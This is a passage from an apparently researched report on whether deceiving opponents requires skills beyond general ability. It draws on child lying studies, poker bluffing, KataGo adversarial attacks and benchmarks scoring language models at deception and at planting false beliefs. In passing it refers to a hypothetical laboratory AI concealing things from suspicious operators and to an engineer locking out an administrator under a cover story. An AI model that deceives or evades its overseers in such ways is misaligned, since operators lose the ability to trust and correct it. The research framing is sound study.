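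Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, report that Ding and colleagues repeated the game on six consecutive days after the training. Lying became more common in both groups, though the trained children lied more throughout. Playing the game evidently taught the control children something too.

Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie* describes another experiment, which followed this kind of learning over ten days. At first, most of the children made no effort to deceive and lost every round. Within a few sessions, most discovered that they could win by deceiving and then did so consistently. Some worked this out on the first day, while others were still losing on the tenth. Children with better theory of mind tended to learn to deceive sooner. This closely matches what the head-start claim predicts,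 and is a clearer example than the jays that guarded food only after stealing. It is a correlation, though, and children who are good at theory of mind may be quick learners in other ways.

Practice at deceiving also seems to improve theory of mind. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* reports a second experiment that Ding and colleagues published in 2018. They randomly assigned 42 children, who averaged 40 months old and could not yet deceive, to two groups. On four consecutive days, all the children played a game in which they hid a treat in one hand and an adult guessed which hand held it. The experimenters taught one group how to deceive, and only that group improved significantly in theory of mind and executive function.

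Transfer in both directions is to be expected if people use the same ability to lie and to understand others generally. In the 2018 experiment, however, the children who knew the trick presumably spent four days winning popcorn while many of the others lost it, and winning may have made them keener on the tests that followed.

Studies of children outside such training find a weaker link. Gao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses from 2021, by Lee and Imuta and by Sai and colleagues, which both found that children with better theory of mind lie more, but that the effect is small. Lee and Imuta also found that the link was about as strong for prosocial lies, which are meant to benefit someone else, as for antisocial ones. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that lying to benefit someone else was related to understanding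 false beliefs among 109 children aged three to five.

Gao and colleagues tested whether their own training would affect prosocial lying. They gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present and selected 66 who did not pretend to like it. About half then spent four weekly sessions discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, jokes and double bluffs, while the rest discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks later, the first group was more likely to tell the polite lie, but the difference had gone after six months. Each group had its own class and teacher, either of which may account for some of the effect. Still, together with the 2015 experiment, the result suggests that similar training can help children lie both to spare someone's feelings and to cheat someone out of a sticker.

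It is less clear which part of theory of mind helps children lie. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Lying developed faster in children who understood that people want different things and that people know only what they have had access to, and in those with better impulse control. Understanding false beliefs did not predict how fast lying developed. This fits poorly with the usual account of the 2015 experiment, that learning about false beliefs made the children lie. But the training in that experiment combined several kinds of task with a lot of talk about mental states, so something simpler than understanding false beliefs may have been enough.

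### The same lie for a partner and against a rival

A polite lie about a present and a lie to win a sticker differ in more than who benefits. Tsoi and colleagues removed most of the other differences with a game in which the same lie wins whether the players cooperate or compete. A child hides stickers under one of two cups while an adult's eyes are closed, and the adult then asks where they are. In the competitive version there is one sticker, and the adult keeps it if she finds it. In the cooperative version there are two, and the players get one each if the adult guesses *wrong*. The adult always picks the cup the child points to, so the child wins either version by pointing to the empty one.

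Among 120 four-year-olds, the younger ones won more stickers when cooperating than when competing, and the older ones did about equally well at both. Adults who played a similar game online also won more stickers when cooperating, 71 percent against 51 percent in one study and 81 percent against 66 percent in another. Tsoi and colleagues conclude that people use theory of mind better in cooperation than in competition, the reverse of the chimpanzees' pattern.

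Another explanation for the adults' results is that some of them were probably guarding against an opponent who might adapt, and lost stickers because this one never did. The competitive version is in effect a zero-sum game, and an opponent may stop believing what she is told. Pointing to the full cup half the time and the empty one half the time wins about half the stickers whether she believes it or not, which is close to the adults' 51 percent. The adults also switched between true and false pointing more often when competing (1.31 times against 0.85 in the first study, and 1.16 against 0.64 in the second). Tsoi and colleagues showed that the advantage remained after they allowed for response time, liking for the game and the partner, and discomfort about the deceit, but they did not allow for switching in the same way.

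This explanation fits the younger four-year-olds less well, because the children as a whole switched about equally often in the two versions. They may have found it harder, or been less willing, to mislead someone who would lose by it.

### Locking the box and lying about it

In 1992, the psychologists Beate Sodian and Uta Frith compared deceiving an opponent with obstructing one. A child could keep a thief away from a sweet by locking the box it was in, or by telling the thief that an open box was locked. Autistic children were generally able to lock the box but not to lie to the thief.

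Both the lock and the lie require the child to want to keep the sweet, recognise the thief as an opponent and choose an action that will stop him. Success with the lock shows that the child can do all of this. The lie also requires the child to see that the thief will act on what he believes, even though the box is open. Adversarial competence therefore includes at least two abilities, changing what an opponent can do and changing what he thinks, and a person could be very good at one but poor at the other. World modelling and planning are mostly enough for the first, but the second also needs theory of mind. When the engineer in the opening example moves the servers against her colleagues' wishes, she obstructs the administrator by locking him out of his account and deceives him by inventing an innocent reason for the copying job.

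Baron-Cohen (1992), in *Out of sight or out of mind*, found a similar split within a single hiding game. Autistic children enjoyed keeping the object out of sight but did not treat the game as one of keeping information from the other player. For example, a closed fist hides a penny, but leaving the other hand open and empty reveals where the penny is. Success at deception was also closely associated with success on a false-belief test.

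An alternative explanation is that lying demands more self-control than locking a box, because the child has to suppress the truthful answer, which comes to mind first. Difficulty suppressing it may well be why ordinary three-year-olds point to the right container. The evidence on autism is harder to explain entirely this way. The review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* includes one study in which training in theory of mind improved autistic children's and adolescents' performance in a deception game, and another in which children who understood false beliefs better tried to deceive more often (*r* = 0.46).

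The same review also shows that successful deception can be weak evidence of understanding another mind. In one study, six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults (43 percent) passed the deception task, but only two of the six could correctly say where their opponent would look. The other four had found a move that worked without being able to predict its effect, which may be enough until the opponent does something new.

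### From a first lie to sustained opposition

To tell a first deliberate lie, a child must see that someone else can be wrong, and must hold back the truth for a moment. Every later lie requires the same two abilities. Keeping the lie going is harder. In a common test, an adult tells a child not to peek at a toy, leaves the room, and later asks whether the child peeked. A child who denies it and then names the toy has given herself away. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes research that links telling the lie to ordinary understanding of false beliefs, and avoiding such slips to second-order understanding, which concerns what one person thinks about another's beliefs. Results with this test are mixed. To avoid the slip, the child has to consider what the adult thinks she knows. Soares's laboratory AI would have faced much the same problem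 as soon as an operator became suspicious.

Memory probably also matters more by adolescence. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, working memory did not predict how young children's lying developed. But adolescents who conceal something may have to keep track of what they can safely tell people, and *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* lists working memory and self-control among the skills this takes. It also reports that young adolescents with better theory of mind were more likely to lie only occasionally and to tell kinder lies, so how often people lie at that age is a poor measure of how well they can lie.

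The evidence from children does not cover counter-adaptation. In the 2018 experiment, the adult had a theory of mind but could not adapt, because she had to choose whichever hand the child indicated. A single trick could therefore win every round for four days. An older brother would stop believing the trick by the second day, and the child would then have to point to the correct hand sometimes to keep him guessing. The ten-day game shows that children can find a winning move after repeated losses, but not that they can find another once it stops working. These games also did not require children to detect someone else's lie.

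## Game programs that learn by playing themselves

A program that learns by self-play plays against a copy of itself or a slightly older version, so its opponent improves as it does, unlike the adults in the children's games, who had to fall for the same trick every time. The program usually begins by moving at random. After each game it makes the choices that turned out well a little more likely, then plays against the updated version, so its opponent soon has any trick it finds, as well as the counter to it. A program trained this way on a competitive game may have played millions of games against adapting opponents and none with a partner. An AI system trained only on approved work would have a lot of practice working with others and little or no practice against adapting opponents.

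### A bluff worked out by arithmetic

In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn described a form of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, a king, a queen and a jack. Each of two players puts one unit into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player can check, which means betting nothing, or bet one unit. If he checks, the second player can check too, and the higher card takes the pot. Or she can bet one unit, and he must then either fold, which gives her the pot, or call by adding a unit of his own, after which the higher card wins. (If he bets first, she has the same choice between folding and calling.)

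If he has checked, she should bet with the king, because she cannot lose. She should check with the queen, because a jack would fold to her bet, winning her nothing extra, and a king would take an extra unit from her. With the jack, the lowest card, she is certain to lose her ante if she checks, but if she bets, he may fold a queen and let her win.

How often she should try this depends on what he does when he holds the queen and faces a bet. She has the king or the jack, and before the bet these were equally likely. She bets with every king and with some fraction *b* of her jacks, so the chance that her bet is a bluff is *b*/(1 + *b*). Folding costs him 1. Calling wins him 2 if she has the jack and costs him 2 if she has the king, which on average comes to

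2 × *b*/(1 + *b*) − 2 × 1/(1 + *b*) = −2(1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*).

This equals −1, the result of folding, when 2(1 − *b*) = 1 + *b*, which gives *b* = 1/3. If she bluffs with one jack in three, one bet in four is a bluff, and he loses the same amount on average whether he calls or folds.

She has good reason to leave him indifferent. Let *c* be the fraction of queens with which he calls, and suppose for simplicity that he always opens with a check, as he does in one of the game's equilibria. Averaged over the six possible deals, her gain per hand is (*b* + *c* − 3*bc*)/6. If she never bluffs, her gain is *c*/6, and he can reduce it to zero by folding every queen. If she always bluffs, it is (1 − 2*c*)/6, and he can make her lose 1/6 of a unit per hand by calling with every queen. At *b* = 1/3 the terms in *c* cancel, and she gains 1/18 of a unit per hand whatever he does with his queens.

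A program can reach this rate by self-play without being told what a bluff is. If it starts by never betting with the jack, the opposing copy soon learns to fold its queens, since every bet it meets comes from a king. Betting with the jack now loses 2 against a king but wins 1 against a queen, an average loss of half a unit, which is better than the certain loss of 1 from checking. So the program bluffs more. Once it bluffs with more than a third of its jacks, the copy does better by calling with its queens, and as it calls more often, bluffing becomes worse than checking. The bluffing and calling rates keep shifting in response to each other, and under a suitable learning rule their averages settle at a third each.

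The bluff is real concealment, because a bet no longer reveals which card the player holds. Yet no step of the calculation refers to belief, trust or lying. The three-year-olds, by contrast, began to mislead a competitor after lessons about other minds. The calculation relies instead on a complete description of the game, with every card, move and payoff specified in advance. The engineer who hides her server move from her colleagues has no such description of her situation.

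### Safe play, and Pluribus

Her 1/18, like the attacker's 0.375 in the example of the two roads, illustrates that in two-player zero-sum games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is sure of at least a certain average result against *any* opponent. That result assumes his best reply, and any other reply leaves her as well off or better off. She does not need to know anything about him in particular, or to respond if he changes his habits. However, as on the two roads, she never takes full advantage of his mistakes.

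In games with exactly two sides, fixed rules and strictly opposed interests, enough calculation can in principle replace experience of particular opponents. This supports the view that general ability suffices, although few contests outside card games meet those conditions.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, described Pluribus, a program that learned six-player poker by self-play, without any record of human games. In each round of training, Pluribus simulated a hand, then reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It could do this because it played every position itself and so had access to every player's strategy. It kept a running total for each alternative and chose those with higher totals more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy from this procedure provably approaches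 an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm used it for six players without such a proof. The main computation took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

During a match, Pluribus first calculates what it would do with every hand it might be holding, and balances these choices so that its bets reveal little about its hand. It then looks up the action for the hand it really has. This is the one-in-three bluff on a much larger scale, and it can look just like nerve. Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, published a clip of Pluribus beating professionals with a huge bluff.

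Thirteen poker professionals, each with more than a million dollars in winnings, took turns playing against Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds (forced opening bets) per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Brown and Sandholm call the first figure a very high win rate against players of this standard, though the lower end of its margin of error is close to zero.

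Pluribus never adjusts to its opponents. Every player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could adapt to its play, yet its results held fairly steady over the 12 days. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* quotes Brown saying that it wins even when professionals have time to study its play and adapt. This is some evidence that Pluribus is hard to exploit, but 12 days is not long. Brown and Sandholm mention that programs had beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and that people learned to beat those programs once they had more experience with them. No one in the poker matches trained a second program to look for weaknesses in Pluribus, and outsiders could not easily do so afterwards because Brown and Sandholm kept the code private to protect commercial poker.

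### When both players want the same thing

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that beating professionals at poker and helping someone cook soup are different kinds of problem, and illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent would score 3 against one, and scores 7 when the human blunders. In the common-payoff game, a program that plans for a perfect partner would score 8 with one, but scores only 1 when the human blunders. Planning for a perfect opponent guarantees a minimum score against any opponent, but planning for a perfect partner gives no such guarantee, because a partner's mistakes hurt both players.

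Two players can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. When two people meet in a corridor, they pass easily if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if they follow different rules. Each rule is an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on whether both people follow the same one. Kuhn poker also has many equilibria (the first player has infinitely many to choose from), but they all do equally well against the second player's equilibrium strategy, so it doesn't matter which one the first player picks. If two programs learn the corridor game separately and are equally likely to settle on either rule, half of the pairs will collide, even though each program can pass a copy of itself every time.

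Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that programs also learn less from self-play in cooperative games. In a competitive game, each side gains by exploiting weaknesses in the other's play, so training keeps producing new situations. Once two cooperating copies of a program find a rule that works, training gives them no incentive to try another, because neither gains by switching alone.

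Carroll and colleagues tested all this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for them to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup, and both receive the same reward. The researchers trained programs separately for each of five kitchens. Some programs learned by self-play or in a population of similar programs, while others learned alongside a model that imitated people. The researchers built this model from about half of the roughly 16 games between people that they had recorded in each kitchen. They used the remaining games to build a second imitation model, which served as the test partner.

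The self-play programs did extremely well with copies of themselves but struggled, when paired with the imitation human, to match a program that only copied human play. Programs that had practised with a human model did much better with the imitation human. Then 60 real people played, each with one type of program. The programs that had practised with the human model scored higher in three of the layouts and about the same in the other two. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01 against self-play) but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people partly closed the gap by learning the self-play programs' odd habits.

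Some of those habits were odd. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only the top one and waited beside it while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept walking into people until they gave way.

Another test, in two of the kitchens, bears more directly on the common core. Carroll and colleagues used a planner that already knew the rules and recomputed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks after every step. Its scores still fell steeply with the imitation human, apparently because it planned for a partner who moved as efficiently as it did. It did well again when it had an exact model of its partner, but with a slightly wrong model it sometimes did much worse, because the two cooks got stuck repeating the same moves. Knowing the kitchen and planning well were therefore not enough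 for good cooperation, even with a partner who shared its goal.

People also differ in their conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) examined moments in the ring-shaped kitchen when the right move depends on the partner's convention. The convention from plain self-play worked in about half of them. Of the programs compared, only the one trained on several deliberately different conventions scored higher with people than expert human partners did on average.

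### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues questioned their own conclusion, suggesting that the programs might have lacked variety rather than human data. A program trained on arbitrary kitchens, they argued, would have to learn more general ways of working together. Jha and colleagues ran essentially that experiment. Their program trained only with itself, but in newly generated kitchens drawn from up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> solvable layouts. It did not train in the five standard kitchens. In simulation, it still cooperated better with unfamiliar partners in those five kitchens than programs that had trained in them, including programs that had trained with many different partners. In 100 further kitchens that were new to every program, the programs trained in a single kitchen scored zero.

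The results with people were more mixed. Eighty participants played in the two hardest of the standard kitchens. The widely trained program scored higher than ordinary self-play and than FCP, a well-known method that trains with a population of partners. It scored lower than E3T, which had learned to predict what others would do and had trained in the test kitchen with a partner whose moves were partly random. But people rated the widely trained program best to work with, and it bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues think that training in so many kitchens may have taught it a general norm of getting out of people's way, and that this sometimes lowered its score when its partner played badly.

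*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners. It reports that, in games with 73 participants, this approach coordinated better with people than several earlier methods, including that of Jha and colleagues.

In the Overcooked experiments, cooperation required more than general capability. A program could play almost perfectly with a copy of itself but hinder an unfamiliar partner, and training with simulated human partners helped. This complicates the usual dispute, in which both sides tend to assume that any capable agent can cooperate and argue about whether opposition requires something more. If experience with opponents is a separate ingredient, experience with partners seems to be one too, and poor performance against opponents would then not prove that only opposition requires something beyond general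 capability.

On the other hand, none of these programs has much general ability. A program trained in one kitchen has learned only about that kitchen, so its failure with strangers is little evidence of how an agent with broad knowledge of human behavior would do. Jha and colleagues found that training in varied kitchens made their program better with partners it had never met, which suggests that broad practice can partly replace specific experience. It is unclear whether the same breadth would help against opponents. Jha and colleagues raise a version of that question, noting that nobody has established whether a similar approach could produce a machine able to harm unfamiliar people in many different situations.

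### KataGo and the ring of stones

Go should be ideal for self-play because it is a two-player, zero-sum game with no hidden information. In 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, which had learned mainly by playing itself and was far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat it.

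Their attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It had no access to the network's internals, but it could query the network for KataGo's likely move in any position and use the results to plan its own moves. The first version exploited a loophole in the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, and Wang and colleagues then blocked the exploit with a simple rule about passing. The second version found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until very late, often until one move before the capture.

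When KataGo searched about 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of only 50 games. Yet the attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong human player, learned its method from the game records and used it to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

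KataGo's developers began repairing the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring was already forming. By the following May, the original attacker almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a modified ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own: later networks trained on many more ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which a defender trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against that defender. The third was a Go program built on a transformer, a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three defences, although giving the defender more search often made the attacks less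 successful.

| Defender | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Another ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
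| KataGo, December 2023 | An attacker with a new trick, not a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A ring attacker using larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

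The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, so the results show the program's past weaknesses rather than its strength in 2026.

### Why so strong a player had such a hole

A comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* attributed KataGo's weakness to its type of network and to self-play. According to the comment, such networks favour quick local rules for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and these rules fail on large rings. Rings are also very rare in self-play, so training did little to correct these rules. The transformer program has a different kind of network but was vulnerable to the same attack, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Beyond the Board* also attributes the weakness to too few examples of rings.

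If so, KataGo has the same problem as the program in the ring-shaped kitchen. KataGo had hardly ever played an opponent who built a ring, just as the kitchen program had never trained with a partner who went round the other way. Competitive self-play should in theory expose such gaps, since an opponent gains by finding them, but two copies of the same program overlook the same mistakes. The guarantee in Kuhn poker depends on reaching an equilibrium, and Go is much too large for anyone to compute one.

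Someone who thinks general ability is enough can fairly say that KataGo lacked an ordinary piece of understanding rather than a special adversarial skill. A ring of stones dies like any other group when it runs out of empty points next to it. Human amateurs grasp this easily, and the defence is easy to teach to a beginner. On this view, KataGo would have needed no experience of ring attacks if it had had a better model of the game. But if so, an agent can be superhuman on average and still lack something a beginner can learn, and nobody may notice until an opponent searches for weaknesses. KataGo appeared in 2019 and many professionals had used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did.

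The attacker loses to amateurs but beats the superhuman program KataGo, which also makes it an awkward case for the claim, which everyone seemed to accept, that adversarial success needs general ability. It won because it trained only against KataGo and could consult KataGo's own network instead of guessing what it would do. The attacker needed a model of the other player, but the experimenters supplied most of it. An attacker without such access has to build its own. When Wang and colleagues' attacker played two other superhuman programs while still planning as if it faced KataGo, it won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

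KataGo was vulnerable to an opponent who studied it. This is a large gap in adversarial competence, but it does not show whether the benefits of cooperative training carry over, because KataGo had no such training. Its count of adversarial encounters, *k* in the earlier notation, was enormous, but nearly all of them were with itself. The result therefore shows that experience of opposition must also be of the right kind, which *k* does not measure.

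The contest was also lopsided because KataGo could not revise its play between games, whereas a human professional who lost to a ring would at least be wary of rings in the next game. The attacker could therefore lose thousands of times while looking for a weakness and then exploit it without limit.

The nine rounds of attack and defence come closest to a fair contest. With a modest amount of search, each new defender beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95 percent of the time and kept beating the earlier ones. The next attacker then usually found another kind of ring. These rings look much alike to a human player, but the defenders never seemed to learn what the rings had in common. Even so, the attackers used 18 times as much computing power as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates itself while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. Such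 a program would have to practise counter-adaptation, which KataGo never had the chance to do.

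## Language models scored in cooperative and deceptive roles

KataGo plays only Go, so its games cannot show whether an agent that plays well against opponents also plays well with partners. A large language model can play a cooperative or a deceptive role in the same game after reading a page of rules. Researchers can therefore test many models in both roles and see whether the same ones do well in each, as they should if general ability is enough for both.

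### A liar, a witness and a judge

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduce the party game Mafia to a version with a single conversation, called Mini-Mafia. The four players are a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then each post two short messages and vote secretly on whom to arrest. The mafioso wins by escaping arrest. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the surviving villager, who knows neither player's role, has the deciding vote.

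The mafioso therefore has to deceive the villager, the detective has to disclose the truth convincingly, and the villager has to detect which of the two is lying. Costa and Vicente predict the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, with the formula

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

where logit(*p*) means the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deception, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosure, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If *m* equals *d*, or if *v* is zero, the villager might as well toss a coin, and *p* is one half.

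For example, when the model Grok 3 Mini played all three roles, the mafioso won 8 games out of 100, so *v*(*m* − *d*) was ln(8/92), or −2.44. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced it as the detective, the mafioso won 72 games out of 100, and *v*(*m* − *d*) rose to ln(72/28), or 0.94. Only the detective changed, so under the formula the whole increase comes from a lower *d*.

If the villager were half as sensitive, the two values would shrink to −1.22 and 0.47, and the mafioso would win 23 percent of games against the good detective and 62 percent against the poor one. A more sensitive villager thus helps a good detective but hurts a poor one, so *v* measures how readily the villager sides with whoever argues better, which is not quite the same as detecting lies.

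Costa and Vicente tested ten models, the newest from 2025, in all three roles. In each role, a model played in five different backgrounds, each with a single model filling the other two roles. They ran 100 games for each of the 140 distinct combinations, 14,000 in total. They then fitted the formula to four-fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest with a mean squared error of 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for a constant guess. So three numbers per model describe these games fairly well.

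The averages below are out of 100 games, taken over the five backgrounds.

| Model | Wins as mafioso (deception) | Wins as detective (disclosure) | Wins as villager (detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6 | 70.8 | 54.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
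| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4 | 74.0 | 57.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6 | 50.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2 | 67.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 22.6 | 56.0 |

Costa and Vicente conclude that the models are strongly specialised. GPT-5 Mini was the best at disclosure but only sixth at deception. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the better deceivers but the worst at detection, where it did not do much better than guessing. In one game it wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest her.

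### Two correlations from one table

The averages in the table and the correlations below are this report's own calculations from the win counts in Costa and Vicente's appendix. Across all ten models, deception and disclosure correlate at 0.76, which looks like good evidence for a common core. But three of the models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than leading models have. Without those three, the correlation falls to 0.21, which looks more like specialisation.

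Both figures can be right. The three small models did badly as liars and as witnesses. In 69.9 percent of its games as detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, which suggests that it had not understood the game rather than that it argued badly. Similarly, reading and arithmetic would correlate strongly in a group aged from four to forty, because four-year-olds are bad at both. Among forty-year-olds alone, the correlation would be much weaker even though the skills themselves were the same, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

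A small model of the scores shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each deception score is the sum of general ability and a skill specific to lying, and each disclosure score is the sum of the same general ability and a skill specific to telling the truth. Let the two specific skills be unrelated and have the same variance, *s*². The correlation between the scores is then

*r* = Var(*g*) / (Var(*g*) + *s*²)

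where Var(*g*) is the variance of general ability among the models tested. If it is three times *s*², *r* is 0.75. If it is a quarter of *s*², *r* is 0.2. General ability contributes to every individual score in exactly the same way in both cases. Only the choice of models differs. In the real data, disclosure runs from 22.6 to 74.0 among all ten models but only from 63.4 to 74.0 among the larger seven.

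The correlation of 0.76 therefore mostly supports the undisputed claim that very weak agents fail at both kinds of task. Testing whether general ability is *sufficient* requires capable models, and seven are too few. The 95 percent confidence interval for their correlation of 0.21 runs from −0.64 to 0.83. Luck in individual games is a smaller problem, since each average comes from 500 games and has a standard error of about two points. Correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about 0.27.

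Deception correlates slightly more strongly with detection among the larger models, at 0.53 (0.63 among all ten). This would make sense if telling lies and spotting them both depended on imagining how a story sounds to someone else. But the 0.53 figure is based on the same seven models, and Grok 3 Mini's unusually good detection strongly influences it.

The choice of prompt adds more uncertainty. Costa and Vicente replaced their instructions of about 800 words with a 12-word prompt and measured deception again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. The correlation with the original scores was again about 0.5 when they used the short prompt with eight rounds of discussion instead of two. Across the ten models, deception scores predicted disclosure scores under the same prompt at least as well as they predicted deception scores under a different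 prompt. The models' ranking changes easily with the prompt, so it supports only tentative conclusions.

Treating disclosure as the cooperative role is also a problem because the detective has an opponent. The detective and the villager want the same outcome, but the detective must compete with the mafioso to persuade the villager. Speaking last helped both by similar amounts, about 6 percentage points for the mafioso and 7 for the detective. Scores in the two roles are therefore likely to correlate somewhat, even if skill at working with a willing partner is unrelated to skill at deception.

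### Bringing about true and false beliefs

A model might do well at Mini-Mafia simply because it is eloquent. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested models without conversation. They listed beliefs that characters in a story should end up with, and the models had to produce those beliefs by moving people and objects. To give Liam the true belief that Ava is in the break room, a model can send both of them there. To make that belief false, the model also has to send Liam away and then move Ava while he cannot see her.

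Slater and colleagues offer a closer comparison than Mini-Mafia, because both of their kinds of task use the same rooms, characters and six possible actions. The difference between the two kinds resembles that between helping someone keep track of things and deceiving them. The study ran 600 tasks in five settings, including a hospital, a military base and a wedding reception. Some tasks involved what one character believes about another's beliefs, and some combined up to three goals. Six models attempted every task. Forty people did 15 tasks each in a click-and-drag version, so each task had one human attempt.

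Every model did better at producing true beliefs than false ones, and so did the people. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of the odds on a true-belief task. At that ratio, a model that passed 90 percent of the true-belief tasks would pass 60 percent of the false-belief tasks. GPT-5, the only model that outperformed the people, succeeded on about 80 percent of all tasks. Only a little over a quarter of the tasks were about true beliefs, so even if GPT-5 passed all of those, the gap between its success rates on the two kinds of task was at most about 27 percentage points. Slater and colleagues' test statistic for the people implies a gap of roughly 30 to 36 points.

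They also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story, so that the model only had to work out what everyone believed. Having to act instead of answering questions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success by about a third on true-belief tasks, but by about seven-eighths on false-belief tasks. It could often tell that a given series of events would mislead a character, yet failed to arrange such a series itself. GPT-5 did about as well at arranging false beliefs as at answering questions about them.

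That pattern fits the idea of a common core fairly well. Among these models, the gap between understanding a deception and carrying one out was large for a middling model and had almost disappeared for the strongest. GPT-5 didn't need to be shown how to deceive Liam in particular. But its training data must contain many stories in which someone moves an object while someone else is out of the room, so its number of previous encounters with deception, *k* in the earlier notation, is unknown.

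Slater and colleagues call the advantage for true beliefs a positive signal for alignment. This seems too hopeful. The false-belief tasks are harder in an ordinary way, because the model has to control what a character does *not* see as well as what he sees, and this usually takes more steps. The people had the same trouble, and people deceive one another perfectly well. The advantage also gives no reason to think that the models were unwilling to deceive. (In the sticker game of Tsoi and colleagues, where exactly the same lie won in both versions, adults were still better at cooperating, so extra steps may not be the whole explanation for people.)

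The characters in these tasks go where the model sends them, without becoming suspicious or adapting their behaviour. A real person in Liam's position, sent out of the break room for no reason, might look in again when passing.

### Thirty-nine models in ten games

In Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, models play against one another. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 39 models in ten games, based on 147,015 episodes. Five of the games are board games with no hidden information, such as chess and checkers. Three are two-player games with hidden information: poker, a version of the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's stones, and a bargaining game in which neither player knows what the items are worth to the other.

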